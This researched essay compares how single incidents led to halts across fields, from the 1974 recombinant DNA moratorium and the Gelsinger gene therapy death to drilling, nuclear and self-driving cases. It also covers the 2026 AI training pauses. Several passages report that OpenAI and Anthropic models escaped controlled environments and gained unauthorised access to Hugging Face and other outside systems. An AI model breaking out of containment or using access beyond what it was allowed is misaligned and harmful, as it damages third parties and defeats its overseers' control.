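# How single incidents have triggered sector-wide moratoria in emerging technologies

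## The cases and what counts as a moratorium

A moratorium is a temporary stop to a defined activity. In the history of technology, the word is used mostly after accidents, and mostly for stops that also applied to laboratories or companies not involved. Such stops are rare; a fatal accident normally halts only one product or company. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, regulators around the world grounded only that model.

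A few events have a reputation for stopping work across a whole field. When Jesse Gelsinger, a teenage volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, the whole field collapsed "in a flash", according to *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019), an article in the Science History Institute's magazine, *Distillations*. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Toyota took its own test cars off public roads within days. Another commonly cited case is from 1974, when biologists asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). Why would these events stop a field when thousands of other accidents did not?

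Some of these incidents did not stop a field in the usual sense. "The field stopped" can mean that a regulator closed one research programme, that a couple of carmakers took their test cars off the road for a while, or that investors and graduate students went elsewhere. These events have different causes, and anyone asking whether an AI accident could halt AI development needs to distinguish them.

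### Terms

An *incident* is an event in which a technology causes harm or escapes its intended limits, even if no one is injured. One occurred in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services that Fortune (2026) could not name. A fear does not count as an incident, however well founded. For example, the biologists' letter of 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer et al., 1974), rested on what its signatories called "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

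A *sector* is the set of organisations doing the same kind of work, and a halt is *sector-wide* if it covers all or most of them. Whether a halt counts as sector-wide can depend on how broadly the sector is defined. For example, the companies testing driverless cars on public roads are a much smaller sector than carmakers in general, and no crash in 2018 came close to halting the larger one.

A *moratorium*, strictly, is a temporary stop to a defined activity, announced as such, which organisations beyond the one that failed must obey or choose to observe. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010 and killed eleven workers, the US Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico by every company, not only BP, whose well had blown out. In the 1974 recombinant DNA case no organisation had failed, so the test is whether people other than those who asked for the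 stop observed it. They did, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which reports that many scientists protested but all of them complied.

A *regulatory hold* is an authority's order to stop a named trial, product, or class of trials or products until conditions are met. In January 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended research on human subjects at the University of Pennsylvania institute that had run Gelsinger's trial. Organisations not covered by a hold like this may carry on. The two categories overlap when an order covers a whole class of activity, as the drilling order did, because it is legally a hold but applies as broadly as a moratorium.

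A *voluntary suspension* is a halt that an organisation makes without being ordered to. Toyota's in 2018 is a slightly odd example. AFP's *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018) reports that the company declined to speculate about the cause of the Uber crash and said its test drivers needed time to "emotionally process" it. So a suspension need not express any judgement about the technology. Several companies suspending at once can look much like a moratorium from outside, but they have no common terms. Each company chooses which of its activities to stop and can restart them whenever it likes.

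A *funding pause* withholds money for research without prohibiting the research. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. A laboratory with private or foreign money could lawfully have continued. The effect of a funding pause therefore depends on how much of the sector the funder pays for. According to the National Library of Medicine, in the recombinant DNA case the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, paid for the vast majority of projects and could withhold support, which gave its safety guidelines force without legislation.

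The last type is the *chill*, a fall in investment, recruitment or new projects after an incident, without anyone ordering a stop. Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist who helped invent CRISPR gene editing, told Distillations that gene therapy mostly went away "for at least a decade" after Gelsinger's death, and that scientists did not want the term in their grant applications. Nobody announces a chill or has the power to lift it. It is also hard to measure, because that requires guessing how much work would have gone on without the incident.

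AI companies have lately preferred the word "pacing", which doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes pacing within a company, meaning a series of decisions to put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the field, which would need governments and companies to coordinate. Pacing within a company may involve a voluntary suspension or only a slower schedule, while pacing across the field could include a moratorium but doesn't have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the term "anodyne" and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

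In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for slowing down instead. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text) by at least six weeks. In a passage from the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. This makes it a voluntary suspension by one company.

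### Four questions

Most disputes about whether a field stopped are about what activity stopped, who stopped doing it, on whose authority, for how long, and what condition would end the stop.

A moratorium nearly always covers less than its name suggests. In their 1974 letter, which the National Library of Medicine describes as a request for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, Berg and colleagues asked scientists to defer only two types of experiment: those giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and those joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only that scientists carefully weigh plans to put other animal DNA into bacteria. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US regulators issued no new operating licences for about a year, but most of the country's working reactors kept running. In August 2026,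 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Establishing who stopped also requires checking who continued, because coverage of one company's pause can give the wrong impression of the sector. Four days after the Uber crash, AFP reported that Uber and Toyota had stopped testing on public roads, while BMW said its project would continue unaffected and Nissan did not comment. Toyota continued to test semi-autonomous cars on closed circuits.

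The authority behind a moratorium determines what happens to an organisation that refuses. The eleven signatories of the 1974 letter sat on a committee of the National Academy of Sciences and had no power to punish anybody, whereas the FDA could enforce its order. Courts can still overturn a government order. A federal judge struck down the drilling moratorium in June 2010, and the Interior Department had to issue a second order in July. No government backed the AI pauses of 2026. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported President Trump saying in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, found that several leading executives favoured a coordinated slowdown, while others took offence at the suggestion that their companies could not keep their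 own systems safe.

The length of a pause means little without the *restart condition*, which is what somebody must show or do before work resumes. The 1974 letter called for scientists to wait until they had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate methods to keep the new molecules from spreading, and for an international meeting early the next year to review the matter. Toyota said only that it would resume "at an appropriate time". When OpenAI paused for a second time in September 2026, it told Condon that it would resume when it was confident of having additional safeguards, a condition that the company itself judges. It restarted in October after barring internet access for the training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

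### Seven cases compared

| Case, and what came before the halt | What stopped | Who stopped | On whose authority | How long, and until what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974: no accident | Two types of experiment | Laboratories worldwide | A letter from eleven scientists, without legal force | About seven months, until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 backed a return to work under strict guidelines |
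| Gene therapy, 1999: death of a trial volunteer | Research on human subjects at one institute | University of Pennsylvania | FDA order | No restart; the university closed the programme |
| Self-driving cars, 2018: death of a pedestrian | Tests on public roads | Uber, Toyota and a few others, but not BMW | Each company's own; Arizona also barred Uber | Uber about nine months; Toyota set no date or condition |
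| Virus research funding, 2014: several safety lapses at US government laboratories | New federal money for experiments that might make three kinds of virus more dangerous | Laboratories with US government funding | The US government, as funder | A little over three years, until a new review procedure was ready |
| Offshore drilling, 2010: Deepwater Horizon explosion | New deepwater wells in the Gulf of Mexico; producing wells carried on | All companies drilling there | Interior Department order | Late May to October 2010, with a gap after the court ruling; new safety rules followed |
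| Nuclear power, 2011: Fukushima accident in Japan | Germany's seven oldest reactors, out of 17 | All four companies running German reactors | Federal and state governments | Three months for a safety review; parliament then closed the seven for good |
| AI, 2026: models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems | Some reinforcement learning and some cybersecurity tests | OpenAI and Anthropic | Each company's own | From two weeks to several, until each company had new safeguards; some work stayed on hold for longer |

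The recombinant DNA moratorium is the best-known case of a field halting its own work. It shows that scientists can agree to pause because of an argument about what might happen. No accident preceded it, so it is not evidence that a single failure can stop a sector.

The gene therapy and self-driving car cases each began with a death, but the halts were narrower than their reputation suggests. The FDA's order of January 2000 applied to one institute, and French researchers went on to treat children with an inherited immune disorder by gene therapy in the same period. The wider effect on the field was discouragement. This may well have done more damage than a formal moratorium would have, but the evidence for it in Distillations is largely the memory of one scientist, Doudna, who did not work on gene therapy at the time. Self-driving car companies each decided for themselves whether to stop,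 and some kept driving.

The drilling and reactor cases are therefore the clearest examples of one accident halting companies that had no part in it. The German case is more striking because the accident happened on another continent and no German reactor had failed. In both countries the government already licensed every company in the sector, so it could stop them all without anyone's agreement. The virus funding pause worked similarly, through money rather than licences, but it followed a series of laboratory lapses and a long dispute among virologists, so it can't be traced to a single event.

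The AI pauses of 2026 look most like the self-driving case, in that two companies each acted for itself, and even their link to a single incident is loose. OpenAI gave two reasons for its August pause: the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously capable at cyberattacks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some in the industry credited an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build a way of slowing development. OpenAI's disclosure did, however, lead Anthropic to investigate its own models. Anthropic found three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and only then paused some of its own work.

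These seven cases are on the list because people remember them as halts, so we can't use them to estimate how often an incident leads to a moratorium. A fair estimate would also have to count the accidents after which the rest of the sector carried on.

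## Recombinant DNA: a moratorium before any accident

The method of making recombinant DNA that spread through laboratories from 1973 uses two enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. The first cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs and leaves ends that stick to any other DNA cut the same way. The second seals the join. If one of the pieces is a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, a bacterium that takes in the joined DNA will copy the foreign piece too. One bacterium can become 100 billion in a day, so a researcher soon has many copies. Biologists call this cloning a gene.

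Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use such hybrids to study how genes work in mammals. He worked with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium. In the summer of 1971 she described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, was alarmed because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. If the altered bacteria infected a laboratory worker, and if SV40 genes could cause cancer in people, the bacteria might spread cancer from person to person, though nobody knew whether any of these steps would happen.

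Pollack telephoned Berg, who reacted badly. In the Distillations podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Mertz recalled Berg asking who "this kook" was. But after talking to friends and colleagues, Berg decided that he would have accepted the risk for himself but had no right to accept it for the people around him. He stopped the experiments in December 1971.

Sydney Brenner, another molecular biologist, later explained why this field might need to act before anything went wrong. He warned that, unlike car crashes, its "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious" (quoted in Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*). Stopping work after an escape would not bring the organism back. Similar reasoning lies behind the 2014 pause in virus research funding and some calls to pace AI development.

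### From one laboratory to all of them

Berg's decision bound only his own laboratory, but at first this hardly mattered, because his group's method needed six enzymes and Mertz doubted that anyone else had all six. In 1972 she found a method that needed only two. The next year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used it to clone bacterial genes in *E. coli*, and by October, working with another of Berg's students, John Morrow, they had cloned frog DNA. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, treats the frog experiment as the catalyst for the moratorium, because it suggested that bacteria could copy DNA from almost any species.

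Biologists discussed the dangers at two meetings in 1973. In January nearly 100 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to talk about laboratory safety, especially with tumour viruses. Berg said that doing less than defining the hazards would be playing Russian roulette. Francis Black of Yale thought that even five or ten deaths "might be a small price" for the lives that cancer research would save. Berg then had his staff's blood tested and found that all of them had been exposed to SV40, though none had fallen ill.

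In June Boyer announced the bacterial cloning at a conference in New Hampshire. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the academy passed the question to Berg. By then scientists were ringing him for materials. According to *DOOMSDAY*, a 1977 Time cover story, some of them were planning the tumour virus experiment he had given up.

Berg's committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, and its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* on 26 July. Cohen and Boyer also signed it. The letter's type 1 experiments would give bacteria new resistance or toxins, including combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless those combinations already existed in nature. Type 2 experiments would join DNA from any animal virus, whether or not it causes tumours, to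 DNA that copies itself. Other animal DNA, such as the frog's, was not on the list, but the signatories urged care because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses.

A halt after an accident can end once investigators have found the cause and somebody has fixed it. A moratorium in anticipation of harm has no failure to investigate, so it needs other conditions for ending. The letter would allow work to restart once the hazards had been properly evaluated or adequate containment was available. Evaluating the hazards would have taken years of experiments that few people had begun, and in practice the moratorium ended on the basis of containment.

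### How Asilomar ended the halt

About 140 scientists, most of them American, returned to Asilomar in February 1975, with a few lawyers and journalists. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes four days of near-deadlock. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted the moratorium lifted with or without guidelines. Others disagreed about which experiments were dangerous. On the last evening the lawyers explained that scientists might be personally liable for accidents, which frightened the audience into taking rules more seriously. The organisers wrote through the night, and in the morning nearly everyone accepted the result.

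*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. It recommended that containment match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and said both could change as knowledge improved. This approach worked because people who disagreed about the size of a risk could still agree on precautions.

| Level | Main precautions, each level adding to the one above | Typical experiment |
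|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets | Cloning DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves; lower air pressure inside than outside; bacteria and plasmids that grow poorly outside the laboratory | Cloning DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds |
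| High | Airlocks; showers on leaving; treatment of waste and exhaust air | Giving the more dangerous disease-causing bacteria resistance to further antibiotics |

Mertz's abandoned experiment, copying SV40 genes in *E. coli*, was type 2 in July 1974, and the signatories wanted nobody to do it. The Asilomar rules allowed experiments with animal virus DNA only in a moderate-risk laboratory, using a bacterium and a plasmid that researchers had shown to grow poorly outside it. Such strains were still in development, so Mertz would have had to wait for one.

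She could have avoided the wait by narrowing the experiment. If she had purified one stretch of SV40 DNA and shown that it could not turn cells cancerous, she could have joined it to an existing plasmid at once, still in a moderate-risk laboratory. Once safer bacterial strains became available, she could have moved the work to a low-risk one. Knowing more about the DNA or using a weaker bacterium therefore reduced the other precautions she needed.

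Berg and his co-organisers still wanted scientists to defer cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

The next day, NIH adopted interim rules based on the statement, and it issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976. These graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and bacteria from EK1 to EK3. EK2 required a strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine. NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978, moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level in 1980, and made the rules voluntary a year later.

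### The separate halt in Cambridge

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own halt in 1976, more than a year after the scientists' moratorium ended. Harvard wanted to convert a laboratory for genetic work at a higher containment level, known as P3. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, held public hearings in June and warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium. Time reported that Harvard and MIT agreed to stop P3 research. Laboratories in other cities could continue under the NIH guidelines.

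The council handed the question to a board of residents, none of whom had done biological research. They included a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between two Nobel Prize winners. The halt lasted six months in the end, according to Cambridge Day, and the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The council made those rules law in February 1977.

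Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that people took the scientists' willingness to pause as an admission that the work was dangerous.

The halt does not seem to have hurt Cambridge. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation enabled the Boston area's biotechnology industry. Biogen, an early genetic engineering company, opened its first American facility in Cambridge in 1983, and a city official said that settled rules were part of the appeal. But a city with both Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted such companies anyway.

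### Did everyone observe the moratorium?

The claim that every scientist observed the moratorium comes largely from the people who had asked for it. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) calls it "universally observed", as does the National Library of Medicine. Paul Berg and Maxine Singer had both helped to organise the Asilomar conference. The 1974 letter provided for no inspections or reporting, so a scientist who quietly ignored the moratorium might have left no trace.

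There is some evidence that scientists actually complied with the moratorium. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, set aside his polio studies. Yi, who is critical of much else in the episode, records no breach between July 1974 and the Asilomar meeting.

The Soviet Union is the obvious place to look for a breach. It had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb notes that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarises an article in *Nature*, adds that the programme was meant to use recombinant DNA. Neither account reports that any of the deferred experiments took place during the seven-month moratorium. But nobody outside the programme could have known, so "no known breach" is a safer description than "universally observed".

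The best-documented violation came later, in January 1977, when Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, began cloning the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified for use. His colleagues discovered the mistake on 4 February and went on working with the clones, which they eventually destroyed. The work breached the NIH guidelines but not the moratorium, which had ended two years earlier and had never covered ordinary rat DNA.

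The insulin case suggests that restraint had weakened. Several groups were racing to clone the gene, and an observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that it seemed "almost chic" not to know the NIH rules. But part of the difference may be that violations were easier to detect than during the moratorium. NIH certified plasmids on particular dates, so an investigator could establish that someone had started too early, whereas the moratorium had left no such records.

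### Why it could hold

In 1974 anyone planning an experiment that the letter asked scientists to defer probably needed help from its signatories. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the cutting enzyme, Cohen had isolated the plasmid that he and Boyer used, and other researchers were asking Berg for materials. But researchers were already becoming less dependent on them. Berg said the new method "made it possible for anybody to do anything", and a moratorium two or three years later would have had to cover many more laboratories.

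Scientists were also used to taking advice from the public bodies that paid for most of their work. NIH set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA in 1974, and a British government working party reported on the same kind of research in January 1975. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key adviser on both sides of the ocean. None of these accounts describes NIH threatening anyone's grant during the moratorium, so the funders' influence at that stage was probably indirect. Private money was scarce, and Boyer did not co-found Genentech, which set out to sell products of the technique, until April 1976.

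The list of deferred experiments was also short enough that most people could keep working. The frog experiment of 1973 would still have been allowed, as would much work with harmless bacteria. Research had similarly continued after Berg's private halt in 1971, when Cohen and Boyer moved ahead using DNA that did not come from viruses. Yi thinks Berg's restraint gave them the opportunity.

Finally, the scientists knew roughly when they could argue about the moratorium again. Watson had suggested mentioning the 1975 meeting in the letter, partly to limit the delay. He soon called himself a "jackass" for signing, but because the meeting was only months away, he waited and fought the moratorium there.

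### Criticisms and replies

Many historians now think the scientists drew the agenda too narrowly. Baltimore opened the 1975 meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. The organisers had considered, but decided against, inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers present, told the participants that weighing risks against benefits was "a social decision" that they were not competent to make. He later told Michigan Public (2025) that most of them had mainly been excited about doing the work.

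Berg and Singer replied that they had left ethics out deliberately because time was short, health hazards were more urgent, and human genetic engineering was too remote to discuss usefully. That is a fair defence of a four-day meeting that had to decide whether laboratories could reopen, but it is a weaker defence for leaving out weapons. The organisers relied on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention to deal with weapons, while the Soviet Union, which had signed it, was building a biological weapons programme. However, a debate at Asilomar would probably not have led the Soviet delegates to disclose the programme.

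In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues more broadly that self-regulation of this kind protects scientists' autonomy in the short run but produces "reactive distrust" later. The Cambridge hearings fit his argument, since residents picketed city hall with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". But distrust had other sources too. Vietnam and Watergate were recent, and *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a study of German and American debates, traces much of the public's unease to arguments about redesigning human beings that had begun in the 1960s. Inviting a wider range of people to Asilomar might have helped, but it would not have removed these fears.

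The patent is harder to excuse. Cohen disclosed the cloning method to Stanford's licensing office in June 1974, a month before he and Boyer publicly asked others to hold back, and Stanford applied for a patent in November, during the moratorium. Berg found out shortly before Asilomar. According to South Seattle Emerald, he kept quiet because the news would have made the scientists look as if they wanted the moratorium lifted so they could get rich. Robert Helling, a co-author of the first cloning paper, asked Cohen about the application during the meeting, and Cohen refused to discuss it.

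Cohen defended the patent by saying that the university had taken the initiative, that he would not profit personally, and that income from publicly funded research should go to a university rather than to private companies. He later added that Stanford's licences would require companies to follow the NIH guidelines. The moratorium also did not cover patent filings. But most participants voted on whether to resume work without knowing that some of their colleagues stood to gain from the decision. The patent eventually earned about $255 million for the two universities and the inventors, and Yi finds little evidence that it made research safer.

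Some signatories came to think the danger had been exaggerated. By 1977 Watson was calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response". In February 1978 Berg drafted, but never published, a new letter reporting that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm. In 1995 he and Singer wrote that the scientists who had seen no risk had turned out to be right. By then researchers had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

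This is good evidence that the risk was low, but much weaker evidence that the moratorium was a mistake. In 1974 nobody had done those experiments, and the signatories had said openly that they were guessing. A moratorium in anticipation of harm will often look foolish afterwards, because if nothing goes wrong it is difficult to tell whether the precautions worked or the danger never existed. In this case it probably never did. The moratorium itself delayed two types of experiment by seven months. In 1977 Berg described the political fight that followed as "nightmarish". By 1978 it had produced 16 bills in Congress, none of which became law.

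## Gene therapy: what stopped after a trial death in 1999

The biologists who stopped work in 1974 did so over a hypothetical harm. In 1999, gene therapy, a field that had grown out of theirs, had to respond to a patient's death in a trial. Gene therapy treats disease by putting a working copy of a gene into a patient's cells. To carry the gene in, researchers usually use a virus that they have altered so that it cannot reproduce.

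NIH doctors began the first approved gene therapy trial in September 1990, on a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune disorder. Over the next ten years, researchers around the world started more than 400 others. Thompson (2000) concluded in the FDA's magazine that "little has worked".

### The treatment and the death

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Tucson, Arizona, whose liver made too little ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), an enzyme the body needs to remove ammonia. Boys who make none fall into a coma within days of birth and usually die. Gelsinger had a milder form of the deficiency, which he controlled with pills and a diet very low in protein, although a coma had nearly killed him the year before.

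The University of Pennsylvania trial was a safety study, not an attempt to cure its participants. The researchers hoped it would lead to a treatment for newborn babies with the disease. According to NIH's *Minutes of Symposium and Meeting* (1999), the FDA had asked early on whether these babies might be more suitable patients for the trial. The researchers replied that with babies so ill, they would struggle to tell a death caused by the treatment from one caused by the disease. An organisation of patients' families also preferred adults, who could consent for themselves.

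The carrier was an adenovirus, a type of virus that can cause colds, and doctors infused it into the artery that feeds the liver. Each group of volunteers received about three times the previous group's dose, so the sixth group received 300 times as much as the first. Gelsinger, in the sixth group, received about 38 trillion virus particles. By the second evening he was in a coma. His organs failed, and he died on 17 September 1999, four days after the infusion.

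The altered virus could not reproduce, but its protein shell could still provoke the immune system. An NIH committee described the likely sequence in *Assessment of Adenoviral Vector Safety and Toxicity* (2002). The virus filled the sites where it normally attaches to liver cells, and the surplus spilled into the blood and other organs. The patient's immune system then reacted so violently that it caused clotting throughout his body and his lungs failed. A woman who had received nearly the same dose just before him had only a fever and a temporary drop in phosphate. The committee suspected that harm rises abruptly above a certain dose and considered whether future trials should increase doses in smaller steps.

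### What investigators found

FDA inspectors examined the trial from November 1999 to January 2000 and listed 18 possible violations, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Experts debate FDA charges impact* (2000). Gelsinger had met the entry criteria when he enrolled, but on the day of treatment his ammonia level was high enough to exclude him. The researchers had also agreed not to treat a man as one of the first two volunteers in a group. Gelsinger was the second in his group, and they had not asked the FDA for an exception.

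A more serious lapse came earlier. The trial's rules required the researchers to stop treatment after one severe reaction until the FDA had accepted an explanation. When a volunteer in the fourth group had a severe liver reaction, the FDA let the researchers treat one more person, who reacted the same way. They then treated another without consulting the FDA. That person had the same reaction, and the researchers submitted their summary about two months later. If they had stopped as agreed, the FDA could have reviewed the trial before anyone received Gelsinger's dose.

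The researchers also failed to tell the FDA about some monkey deaths until after Gelsinger died. The consent form the FDA originally reviewed mentioned deaths among monkeys given high doses, but Thompson reports that the researchers did not mention them when discussing the risks with volunteers. The monkeys that died had received about 17 times Gelsinger's dose, adjusted for body weight, so their deaths did not show that his dose was dangerous. A volunteer might still reasonably have wanted to know about them.

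James Wilson, who directed the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, had founded Genovo, a company that helped fund the institute and had rights to its discoveries. Both he and the university owned shares in it. These ties don't prove that money influenced a medical decision, but they made the other lapses look worse. The institute admitted some departures from the trial's rules but denied that they had led to the death, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*. In 2005 the university and a partner hospital paid the US government just over $1 million to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

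### Which trials stopped

The FDA halted Gelsinger's trial immediately. It then searched its files for other trials that might pose the same danger and found 12 applications in which researchers were putting adenovirus into the bloodstream or directly into the liver. Officials called every sponsor, and none reported a similar reaction. The FDA still asked for better monitoring and new consent forms, and it limited the total dose to 2 trillion particles, about a nineteenth of Gelsinger's. It put on hold one trial that exceeded the limit.

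The order of 21 January 2000 was based instead on poor supervision of one trial, which the FDA (2000) said raised concerns about the institute's other trials, whatever carrier they used. To restart, the institute had to submit for FDA review a monitoring plan naming everyone responsible, and either confirm that each study had followed its rules or list every fault and its correction. In March the FDA rejected the institute's defence and extended the suspension indefinitely, according to BioCentury's *FDA blisters U Penn researchers* (2000).

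| Who stopped | What stopped | On whose authority, and why | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania institute | Gelsinger's trial from September 1999; all eight of the institute's applications from January 2000 | FDA: the death, then poor supervision | In May 2000 the university limited the institute to animal and laboratory work |
| Schering-Plough, a drug company | Two liver cancer studies | FDA: technical similarity to Gelsinger's trial | The suspension was temporary |
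| St. Jude hospital in Memphis and Baylor College of Medicine in Houston | Three applications for treating a childhood cancer | FDA: possible contamination with HIV and hepatitis C | FDA tests found neither virus, and both institutions corrected other faults |
| St. Elizabeth's hospital, Boston | Some heart and circulation trials | FDA: no blood test for the protein that the added gene makes | Inspectors found further violations; the case was still open in May 2000 |
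| Cystic Fibrosis Foundation; Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, Boston | Two cystic fibrosis experiments; haemophilia studies | Their own: to review safety | Thompson gives no restart dates |

The FDA's orders covered 13 applications or studies, plus some at St. Elizabeth's, at a time when it had 204 active gene therapy applications, so the common statement that all US gene therapy trials halted is wrong. The claim may have started as a garbled version of the January order, which stopped every trial at one institute, though only five of the eight studies there were active.

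The number of active applications had barely changed by 1 May 2000, when it was 206, according to NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000). But an application can remain active while nobody is receiving treatment. Participation in trials fell even though most researchers remained free to continue. Philip Noguchi, who ran the FDA division responsible for gene therapy, told Thompson it was "way down" because the public did not know what to make of the news.

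### The reports that NIH had not seen

After the death, NIH asked everyone who had run an adenovirus trial for their safety data. The replies revealed 691 serious adverse events in 93 trials. Researchers should have reported each one to NIH immediately, but they had done so for only 39, fewer than 6%. The Cancer Letter's *Republican Contenders Slam FDA Decision In Care Of Boy* (2000), which also covered a Senate hearing on gene therapy, quoted Senator Bill Frist calling the 652 missing reports "inexcusable".

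The 652 adverse events covered any harm that a volunteer suffered during a gene therapy trial, whether or not the treatment caused it, and many of these volunteers had advanced cancer. NIH said it had found nothing to connect the reported deaths with the treatment, according to California Healthline. Raub (2000), a health department official, testified to the Senate that the researchers had reported the events to the FDA properly and on time.

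The FDA generally had to keep trial reports confidential, whereas NIH could discuss them in public, so other researchers and prospective volunteers depended on NIH to learn what had gone wrong in other trials. Some researchers said they thought their duty to report had ended when NIH lost its power to approve trials. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY* noted that every approval letter stated the duty plainly. Other researchers admitted that disclosing deaths and illnesses could damage investors' confidence, even when the treatment had not caused them.

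The missing reports extended doubts about one institute to the whole field. Until then, other researchers could say that Gelsinger had died in a badly run trial. Now it appeared that most of them had also broken a safety rule, and outsiders could not check whether he was the first person killed by gene therapy. BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) had already reported that NIH was never told of at least six patients' deaths, and that one researcher had asked for a death to be kept confidential. A habit of withholding bad news could implicate researchers whatever carrier they used, whereas a flaw in high-dose adenovirus treatment would not have implicated those using other carriers.

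To check whether the Pennsylvania failures were common, the FDA inspected 70 randomly chosen trials in more than two dozen programmes. Noguchi said in 2000 that only one other programme appeared to be in trouble. As far as the inspectors could tell, few trials were run as badly as Gelsinger's, although failing to report to NIH was widespread. The inspectors' finding got much less attention than the 652 reports.

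### The moratorium that nobody put to a vote

In November 1999 Jeremy Rifkin, a long-standing critic of biotechnology, proposed a moratorium on new trials that used viruses to deliver genes. He asked NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee to stop considering such trials, except as a last resort for patients with life-threatening illnesses. He argued that researchers knew too little about the viruses, had financial conflicts of interest, and had not cured anybody in about 300 experiments.

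A working group of the committee opposed both the moratorium and the exception. According to NIH's *Minutes of Meeting* (2000), it reasoned that early trials mainly test safety and rarely help the people in them, and that reserving them for the dying would encourage researchers to promise too much to people with no other hope. Even Rifkin's ally Stuart Newman, a biologist, had pointed out that when volunteers are already ill, researchers can blame the illness for whatever goes wrong.

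Patients' groups spoke against the proposed moratorium, as did a man who said an experimental gene treatment had destroyed nearly all of his lung tumours. BIO (2000), the biotechnology industry's association, later announced that the committee had rejected the proposal, but no member had made a motion, so the committee did not vote. The committee also discussed seven proposed gene therapy trials at the same three-day meeting, which suggests that the field had not come to a standstill.

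A vote in favour would not have stopped existing trials, because the committee only advised NIH and only the FDA could order a hold. Politicians did not press the FDA to stop the field. Frist, who had condemned the oversight system, told The Daily Princetonian (2000) that the research should continue with better protection for patients.

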